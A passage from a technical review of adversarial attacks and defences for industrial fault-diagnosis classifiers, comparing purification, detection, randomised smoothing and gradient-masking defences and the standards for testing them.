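In *A Physics-Aware Latent Diffusion Framework for Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations*, Nikolakis and Catti (2026) tried this on a steel-forming line, for quality control rather than fault diagnosis. A recurrent network predicted whether a steel bar was sound from six seconds of nine signals, such as temperature, coil current and water pressure. The data covered more than 40,000 bars. Nikolakis and Catti also used a digital twin, a simple physical model of the line, to push the purified signals towards values that the process could produce. The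 FGSM and PGD attacks could change each reading by 1 to 3% of its physical range.

| Processing | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Delay for the slowest 5% of bars, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 61.0% | 32 ms |
| Low-pass filter and clipping | 92.9% | 68.4% | 36 ms |
| Diffusion model | 92.1% | 73.2% | 148 ms |
| Diffusion model with digital twin | 92.8% | 81.5% | 193 ms |

The drop in clean accuracy looks tiny, but about 91% of the bars were sound, so a rule that passed every bar would score 91%. The figures under attack are also hard to reconcile. The unprotected network rejected 9.6% of sound bars, so even if it also missed every defective one, its accuracy on this mix would be about 82%, not 61%. The 61% may come from a different mix of bars.

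These attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the purifier. In a smaller check, Nikolakis and Catti let the attacker use the simplest form of BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the purifier left its input unchanged, and averaged the gradient over five random draws. Attacked accuracy at the 3% budget fell by about a further 4.5%. The drop could be larger if the attacker computed the exact gradient through the diffusion model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which studies image purifiers, found that this form of BPDA works well against blurring and compression, because they barely alter a clean image, but much less well against diffusion models, which alter it a lot.

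Studies on images show how much an attacker's knowledge of the purifier can matter. In *PurSAMERE* (2026), a 20-step BPDA attack on small photographs reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers from 86% to 17% and from 88% to 5%. The paper's own method fell from 86% to 69%. *FlowPure* (2025) tested two purifiers and found that the one trained on known attacks did best against attackers unaware of the purifier, while the one trained on random noise did best against attackers with full knowledge of it. A plant that tested only against unaware attackers could therefore choose the purifier that is weaker against informed ones. On ImageNet, a large image collection, *NADD* (2026) reports an accuracy under attack of only 44.23%, which it describes as the best yet for purification or adversarial training.

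Purifiers can also damage the signal. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that they rarely restore the original input and more often smooth the disturbance away. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that current methods damage images too much and proposes keeping more of the low frequencies. This may work less well for vibration signals, because some differences between healthy and damaged bearings appear at several kilohertz.

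### Processing only the suspicious windows

If processing reduces accuracy on clean data, a plant could process only the windows that look tampered with. *DFDAN* (2024) does this for vibration signals. An added network separates features that an attack disturbs from those it does not, uses them to detect attacked windows, and rebuilds those windows in the frequency domain. The existing diagnosis network is unchanged. The abstract reports better robustness and maintained standard accuracy, but gives no figures or information on whether the attacker could target the detector or the rebuilding step.

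*DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) switches between two models instead of repairing the data. A detector trained only on normal data computes 37 features of each window, including simple statistics and measures of signal irregularity, and flags windows that lie far from their neighbours. Flagged windows go to an adversarially trained model and the rest to an ordinary one. The test task was to predict how long simulated aircraft engines would last, not to diagnose faults. When 1 to 20% of the test windows were attacked, the prediction error was up to 64.6% lower than with the ordinary model alone and up to 52% lower than with only the adversarially trained model.

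The idea looks attractive on the TCN's figures. Suppose a detector flags 90% of windows attacked with PGD at ε = 0.06 and 5% of normal ones, and only flagged windows go to the adversarially trained TCN. Clean accuracy would be about 89%, against 77% if that network handled every window, and attacked accuracy would be about 73%. Overall accuracy would exceed that of the undefended TCN once about 2% of windows were under attack, compared with 28% for adversarial training alone. If the attacker learned to evade the detector and it flagged only 10% of attacked windows, attacked accuracy would drop to about 45%.

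Gungor and colleagues computed their attacks only on the prediction models, so they did not test attacks designed to fool the detector as well. The detector scored 89% on average on a measure that gives most weight to catching attacks, but only 78% on one data set when one window in a hundred was attacked. An attacker can also fool a detector deliberately, as Erba and colleagues did on water-plant data.

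### Randomised smoothing

Every defence so far rests on attacks that failed, and a better attack might succeed. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, runs the network on many noisy copies of the window, and returns the most frequent diagnosis. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the network gives this diagnosis for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is above one half, then no disturbance shorter than

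R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, and is 2.33 for *p* = 0.99.

The proof is based on the worst possible network. A disturbance δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the share of copies that keep the original diagnosis falls most when the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that case, the share falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Any other network that starts at *p* keeps at least this share, so the guarantee holds for any architecture.

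With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, R is 1.16. A bearing attack that changes all 2,048 readings by 0.1 has length 0.1 × √2,048, or about 4.5. The guarantee would cover that attack only if it changed each reading by no more than about 0.026.

A higher *p* does not close the gap, because *p* cannot be computed exactly for a deep network and has to be estimated from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same diagnosis, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p* is above 0.99993. That makes R about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. To reach 4.5, σ would have to be about 1.2. If the vibration has a root-mean-square value of 0.2, as assumed earlier for Lee and colleagues' scaling, the noise would then have about 35 times the power of the signal.

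More noise also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers scored 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the effect can differ widely between classes and advises against large σ. In fault diagnosis, accuracy would probably drop first for the faults with the faintest signatures.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) says the main weakness of randomized smoothing is the time needed for prediction and certification. This is a serious obstacle for diagnosing bearings, where a new window of data arrives every 0.17 seconds, but less of one for a chemical plant that records a reading every three minutes.

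Data scaling also affects what the guarantee means. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026), which mentions acoustic inspection of motors and pumps as an application, recommends that researchers report where they add the noise and how they scale the signal. If a plant scales each window by its own range, the certified radius in physical units varies from window to window, just as the attack budget does. An attacker who alters the highest peak also changes how every other reading is scaled, and a guarantee for the scaled window does not automatically cover that change.

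No study appears to have published a certified accuracy for a fault-diagnosis network. The nearest work on sensor data is *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to laser measurements of gases. The Tennessee Eastman data may be the best place to try smoothing for fault diagnosis. Each window has 1,664 numbers, so an attack at the smallest budget, ε = 0.015, has a length of at most 0.61. With σ = 0.3, the guarantee would cover such an attack on any window for which the network gave the same diagnosis on about 98% of noisy copies. The adversarially trained TCN kept 76% accuracy under random noise of that strength, so a useful certificate at this budget seems possible. At ε = 0.06, the length can reach 2.4, and σ would have to be at least 0.64 even if all 100,000 copies agreed.

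## Which defences only appear to work?

Some defences stop the standard attacks by making the gradient they follow zero or misleading, but leave the network's errors in place. Researchers call this gradient masking. The clearest case on the Tennessee Eastman data is defensive distillation. At the largest budget, ε = 0.3, the distilled TCN was still 87% accurate under FGSM. When Pozdnyakov and colleagues computed FGSM on a surrogate model instead, accuracy fell to 26%, below the 33% of a TCN with no defence. Across all six attacks, only adversarial training and the autoencoder kept the TCN above 50% at that budget.

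### How distillation hides the gradient

In defensive distillation, the defender trains one network and then uses its output probabilities as labels for a second network of the same size. A window might get the label "80% inner-race fault, 20% ball fault" instead of simply "inner-race fault". During training, both networks divide their logits *z* (the raw class scores) by a constant *T*, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

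pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Pozdnyakov and colleagues set *T* to 100. In the standard recipe, the second network learns to give confident answers while its logits are divided by 100, so they grow to about 100 times the usual size. The network then runs with *T* = 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the average size of the logits on handwritten digits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

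Suppose the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the next class's in an ordinary network. The next class then has about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the correct class's probability. In the distilled network the gap is 500, and the ratio falls to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the next class's probability as zero. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability and the correct class by its probability minus 1. These weights are all zero here, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the window unchanged.

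The distilled TCN fits this account. Its accuracy under FGSM was 87% at every reported budget from 0.06 to 0.3, as if the attack were hardly changing the windows.

An attacker can get around distillation by dividing the logits by the temperature *T* before computing the gradient. With that and two other small changes, Carlini and Wagner raised the success rate of an existing targeted attack on digits from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security. In their longer paper of the same year, they tried temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between the temperature and the size of the change an attacker needed. Dividing the logits did not make FGSM work again, and they could not explain why.

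*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) noted that distillation protects against white-box FGSM but not against every attack. Pozdnyakov and colleagues reached the same conclusion and described distillation as a gradient-masking technique. Their Carlini–Wagner attack cut the distilled TCN's accuracy to 23%.

### When the attacker who knows less does more damage

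A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including training a surrogate network. At a given perturbation budget, the best white-box attack must therefore do at least as much damage as the best black-box one. If a surrogate attack does more damage than the white-box attacks tested, those attacks failed to find harmful changes that exist within the budget. The defence has then stopped the white-box attacks tested, but may not have made the network any less prone to error.

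*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five signs that a defence may only appear to work because it obscures the gradients attacks rely on: black-box attacks beat white-box ones, single-step attacks beat many-step ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, allowing larger perturbations does not increase the attack's success, and some inputs are still classified correctly even when the perturbation is unlimited.

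The distilled TCN shows several of these signs. At ε = 0.3, random noise reduced its accuracy to 42%, while FGSM left it at 87% and PGD at 81%. PGD probably started from the unaltered window in this benchmark. If it had started from a random point within the budget, each window would have carried random changes with a typical size of 0.17, even with a zero gradient. Random noise of about that size (ε = 0.18) reduced accuracy to 46%, far below the 81% measured under PGD.

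Rounding the readings to 32 values produces a similar anomaly. At ε = 0.3, random noise left the TCN at 45%, but DeepFool left it at 81% and Carlini–Wagner at 71%. FGSM and PGD left it at about 30%, so they evidently had a usable gradient, but DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner probably did not. The autoencoder's results under the surrogate attack, noted earlier, are a milder case.

Image researchers had found these problems years earlier. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the broken defences was a set of input transformations that included reducing the number of brightness levels. Pozdnyakov and colleagues cite it as the source of their rounding defence. Athalye and colleagues got past the rounding with BPDA, introduced in the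 same paper, and a related attack reduced accuracy to 0% against the strongest transformation in the set. The benchmark's distillation and autoencoder defences also come from image defences that attackers had broken by the end of 2017.

### A penalty that works only nearby

Gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss. Apart from a constant factor, the version in the benchmark is

penalty = λ · ‖f(z) − f(x)‖² / h², with z = x + h · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

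Here *f* is the network's output and *z* is the window after a step of length *h* in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The penalty is large if that step changes the output a lot, so training makes the output less sensitive to small changes in each window. Pozdnyakov and colleagues set *h* to 0.001 and λ to 1.

At small perturbation budgets, this defence did about as well as adversarial training. At ε = 0.03, the TCN's lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks was 75%, against 76% with adversarial training and 47% with no defence. At ε = 0.06, its lowest accuracy with this defence fell to 50%. At ε = 0.3, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 5%, compared with 19% for the undefended network and about 3% for guessing among the 29 classes.

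The defence probably fails because the step *h* is too short. An attack that changes all 1,664 numbers in a window by 0.3 has a length of about 12, which is 12,000 times *h*. The network can be flat over a distance of *h* (0.001) and steep further out. Gradient masking is not the cause, since every gradient attack did more damage at ε = 0.3 than the surrogate attack, which left 35%.

The benchmark doesn't include the regularised TCN's clean accuracy. Under the weakest random noise, this model scored 79% and the undefended TCN scored 89%, so the regularisation penalty probably lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

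### Adversarial training on rounded data

Pozdnyakov and colleagues proposed a combined defence, FGSM training on readings rounded to 256 values. It lowered clean accuracy by only one point but failed under PGD. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 42% under PGD and between 74% and 76% under the other five attacks, including 75% under FGSM.

Catastrophic overfitting, the known weakness of FGSM training, would produce such a gap. Zhao and colleagues name training on perturbations of uniform size as one main cause, and this defence used a single budget throughout. The surrogate attack, which also used FGSM, hints at the same problem. The TCN's accuracy under that attack was 70% at ε = 0.03 but 74% at ε = 0.3, although every change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. The network seems to have adapted to large single steps and stayed vulnerable to changes within the budget.

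Athalye and colleagues tested thermometer encoding, which, like rounding, makes the input jump between levels, in this case by turning each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on small photographs under its inventors' own attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30% with BPDA, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. They attributed this to training against a weak attack, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one. A black-box test in the original paper had already reduced accuracy to 67%.

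### Ranking defences by their worst result

The table gives the TCN's lowest accuracy over the six attacks, with the attack responsible, and the average over the same six.

| Defence | Clean | Lowest, ε = 0.06 | Average, ε = 0.06 | Lowest, ε = 0.3 | Average, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 42% (PGD) | 46% | 19% (Carlini–Wagner) | 31% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 76% (several) | 76% | 72% (Carlini–Wagner) | 74% |
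| Autoencoder | 77% | 74% (several) | 75% | 53% (surrogate) | 65% |
| Rounding to 32 values | 82% | 54% (surrogate) | 71% | 29% (FGSM) | 49% |
| Gradient regularisation | not reported | 50% (DeepFool) | 62% | 5% (Carlini–Wagner) | 24% |
| Defensive distillation | not reported | 41% (surrogate) | 63% | 23% (Carlini–Wagner) | 53% |
| FGSM training with rounding | 89% | 68% (PGD) | 78% | 42% (PGD) | 70% |

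Pozdnyakov and colleagues recommend the combined defence for its average effectiveness, but acknowledge that PGD with large budgets defeats it. Its average ranks first at ε = 0.06 and second at ε = 0.3. There is a reasonable case for judging it by the average, because four of the six attacks need the network's weights, which an intruder may not have. Under the other two, noise and the surrogate attack, the combined defence kept at least 72% accuracy at both budgets, about as much as adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 12 points higher.

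An intruder who has a surrogate can run PGD on it as easily as FGSM, but the benchmark did not test that. An attacker who has the model itself can try all six attacks and use whichever works. The average also depends on which attacks the researchers included. Distillation's average of 53% at ε = 0.3 includes 87% and 81% under two attacks that it blocks, and 23% and 26% under two that it does not. Adding another attack that distillation blocks would raise the average without making the network safer. No single attack could have replaced the full set, because five of the six were each the most damaging against at least one defence.

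Even the lowest figures slightly overstate how robust the defences are. Each gives the accuracy under one attack over the whole test set, whereas an attacker can choose the best attack for each window. If accuracy were 70% under each of two attacks but the errors fell on different windows, only 40% of windows would be classified correctly under both.

For a plant that is rarely attacked, the combined defence still looks attractive. Based on the lowest results at ε = 0.06, it outperforms the undefended TCN once about 4% of windows are under attack, compared with 28% for adversarial training. Adversarial training outperforms the combined defence only when more than 60% of windows are under attack. The combined defence's advantage depends on its 68% result under PGD, which a PGD attack with more steps, random starts and better handling of the rounding might well lower. If that result fell to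 the undefended network's 42%, the combined defence would offer no gain over that network.

### A classifier tested only with other networks' attacks

*RES-HD* proposes replacing the neural network with hyperdimensional computing. The classifier computes 10,000 randomly weighted sums of the 100 readings in a window and converts each sum *u* to cos(u + b) · sin(u), where *b* is a random offset. The results form a vector, and the classifier adds up the vectors of all training windows with the same fault to get one vector for that fault. It then makes further passes through the training data, correcting these vectors whenever they misclassify a window. A new window gets the label of the fault vector that points in the most similar direction.

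Gungor and colleagues never attacked this classifier directly. They tested it on adversarial examples generated on a WDCNN, the same ones they used against the recurrent and hybrid networks, with ε = 0.1. Clean accuracy was 1.24 times attacked accuracy on the drive-end CWRU data and 1.30 times on the fan-end data, so the classifier kept roughly 81% and 77% of its accuracy. The best neural network, a GRU, kept about 70%. The paper's headline figure of 67.5% higher resilience comes from the single comparison with the largest gap, while the average advantage over the GRU was 8 to 11%.

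These results show that attacks made for a WDCNN transfer poorly to a very different classifier. As with the hybrid networks, the ranking may largely reflect how much each model resembled the surrogate. The hyperdimensional classifier uses sines, cosines and sums, which have smooth gradients, so an attacker with access to it could attack it directly with PGD. An attacker without access could train another hyperdimensional classifier with different random weights and use that as the surrogate.

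The ratio can also be misleading. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 50% to 40% under attack scores 1.25, while one that drops from 99% to 70% scores 1.41. The first appears more robust, even though the second is more accurate under attack.

### What a sound test requires

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote a checklist for testing defences because other researchers had quickly broken most of the published ones. They mainly call for adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows the defence and tries to defeat it. Such an attack would use BPDA against rounding, a loss based on the logits against distillation, and the gradient through both the autoencoder and the classifier against an autoencoder. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers unaware of the defence nearly worthless.

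The attack also has to run long enough that doubling the number of steps does not lower accuracy further, and it should start from at least ten random points. Attacks on small photographs usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one defence took a million to break. In the bearing studies that report the number of steps, attacks ran for between 10 and 100.

Carlini and colleagues then recommend checking gradient-based attacks with attacks that do not need the defended model's gradient. One uses a surrogate as similar to the defended model as possible, and another uses only the model's outputs. Both should do less damage than the white-box attack.

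Tests should raise the attack budget, the largest change allowed to any reading, until the network fails. If readings run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every window into a flat line at 0.5, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. If a network still scores well at that budget, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on the checklist.

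Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated part of this work. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are forms of PGD that start with steps of 2ε, halve them when progress stalls, and return to the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other is built on a ratio of logits:

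−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the large logits produced by distillation have no effect on it. The third attack searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient and queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two models, and the gap was more than ten points for 13 of them.

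Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. Rounding, for instance, would still disable its three gradient attacks unless the tester added BPDA. AutoAttack also assumes image values between 0 and 1, so a tester would have to adapt it to sensor data. Its targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss uses the fourth-largest logit, so this loss does not work on a two-class detector that only separates healthy from faulty.

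AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness on images, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). A standard is useful because robustness figures depend heavily on how researchers configure the attack, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, reports that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings, and that faulty gradients had inflated the results of diffusion purifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) relays the criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results vary with image resolution.

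### Which fault-diagnosis studies meet it?

None of the fault-diagnosis studies meets all of these requirements, and none appears to have published an AutoAttack result. Pozdnyakov and colleagues come closest, with six varied attacks, a surrogate and a random-noise control, at 20 budgets. They do not state the number of PGD steps or say whether they adapted the attacks to each defence, and their budgets stop at 0.3, where the adversarially trained TCN is still 72% accurate. That network does pass the checks for masking. Besides the surrogate result discussed earlier, larger budgets reduced its accuracy more, and PGD reduced it at least as much as FGSM. Adversarial training with PGD has also held up on images, where Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the level its inventors had reported.

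The bearing studies tested their defences less thoroughly. Wang, Cheng and Du were among the few to raise the perturbation budget until accuracy under PGD reached zero in some runs. Chen and Yan tested their normalisation layer only with FGSM and PGD, and Gungor and colleagues tested their classifier only with transferred attacks. Nikolakis and Catti adapted an attack to their diffusion purifier, but for quality control rather than fault diagnosis.

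*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) is the nearest industrial example of the stricter standard. It tests a detector that finds defects in photographs of products. On four product types, the detector's AUROC fell from 99.6% without an attack to 80.1% under standard AutoAttack with changes of at most 2/255. Because the detector uses random noise, the paper also tests it against a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over many draws of the noise, which lowered the AUROC to 75.6%.
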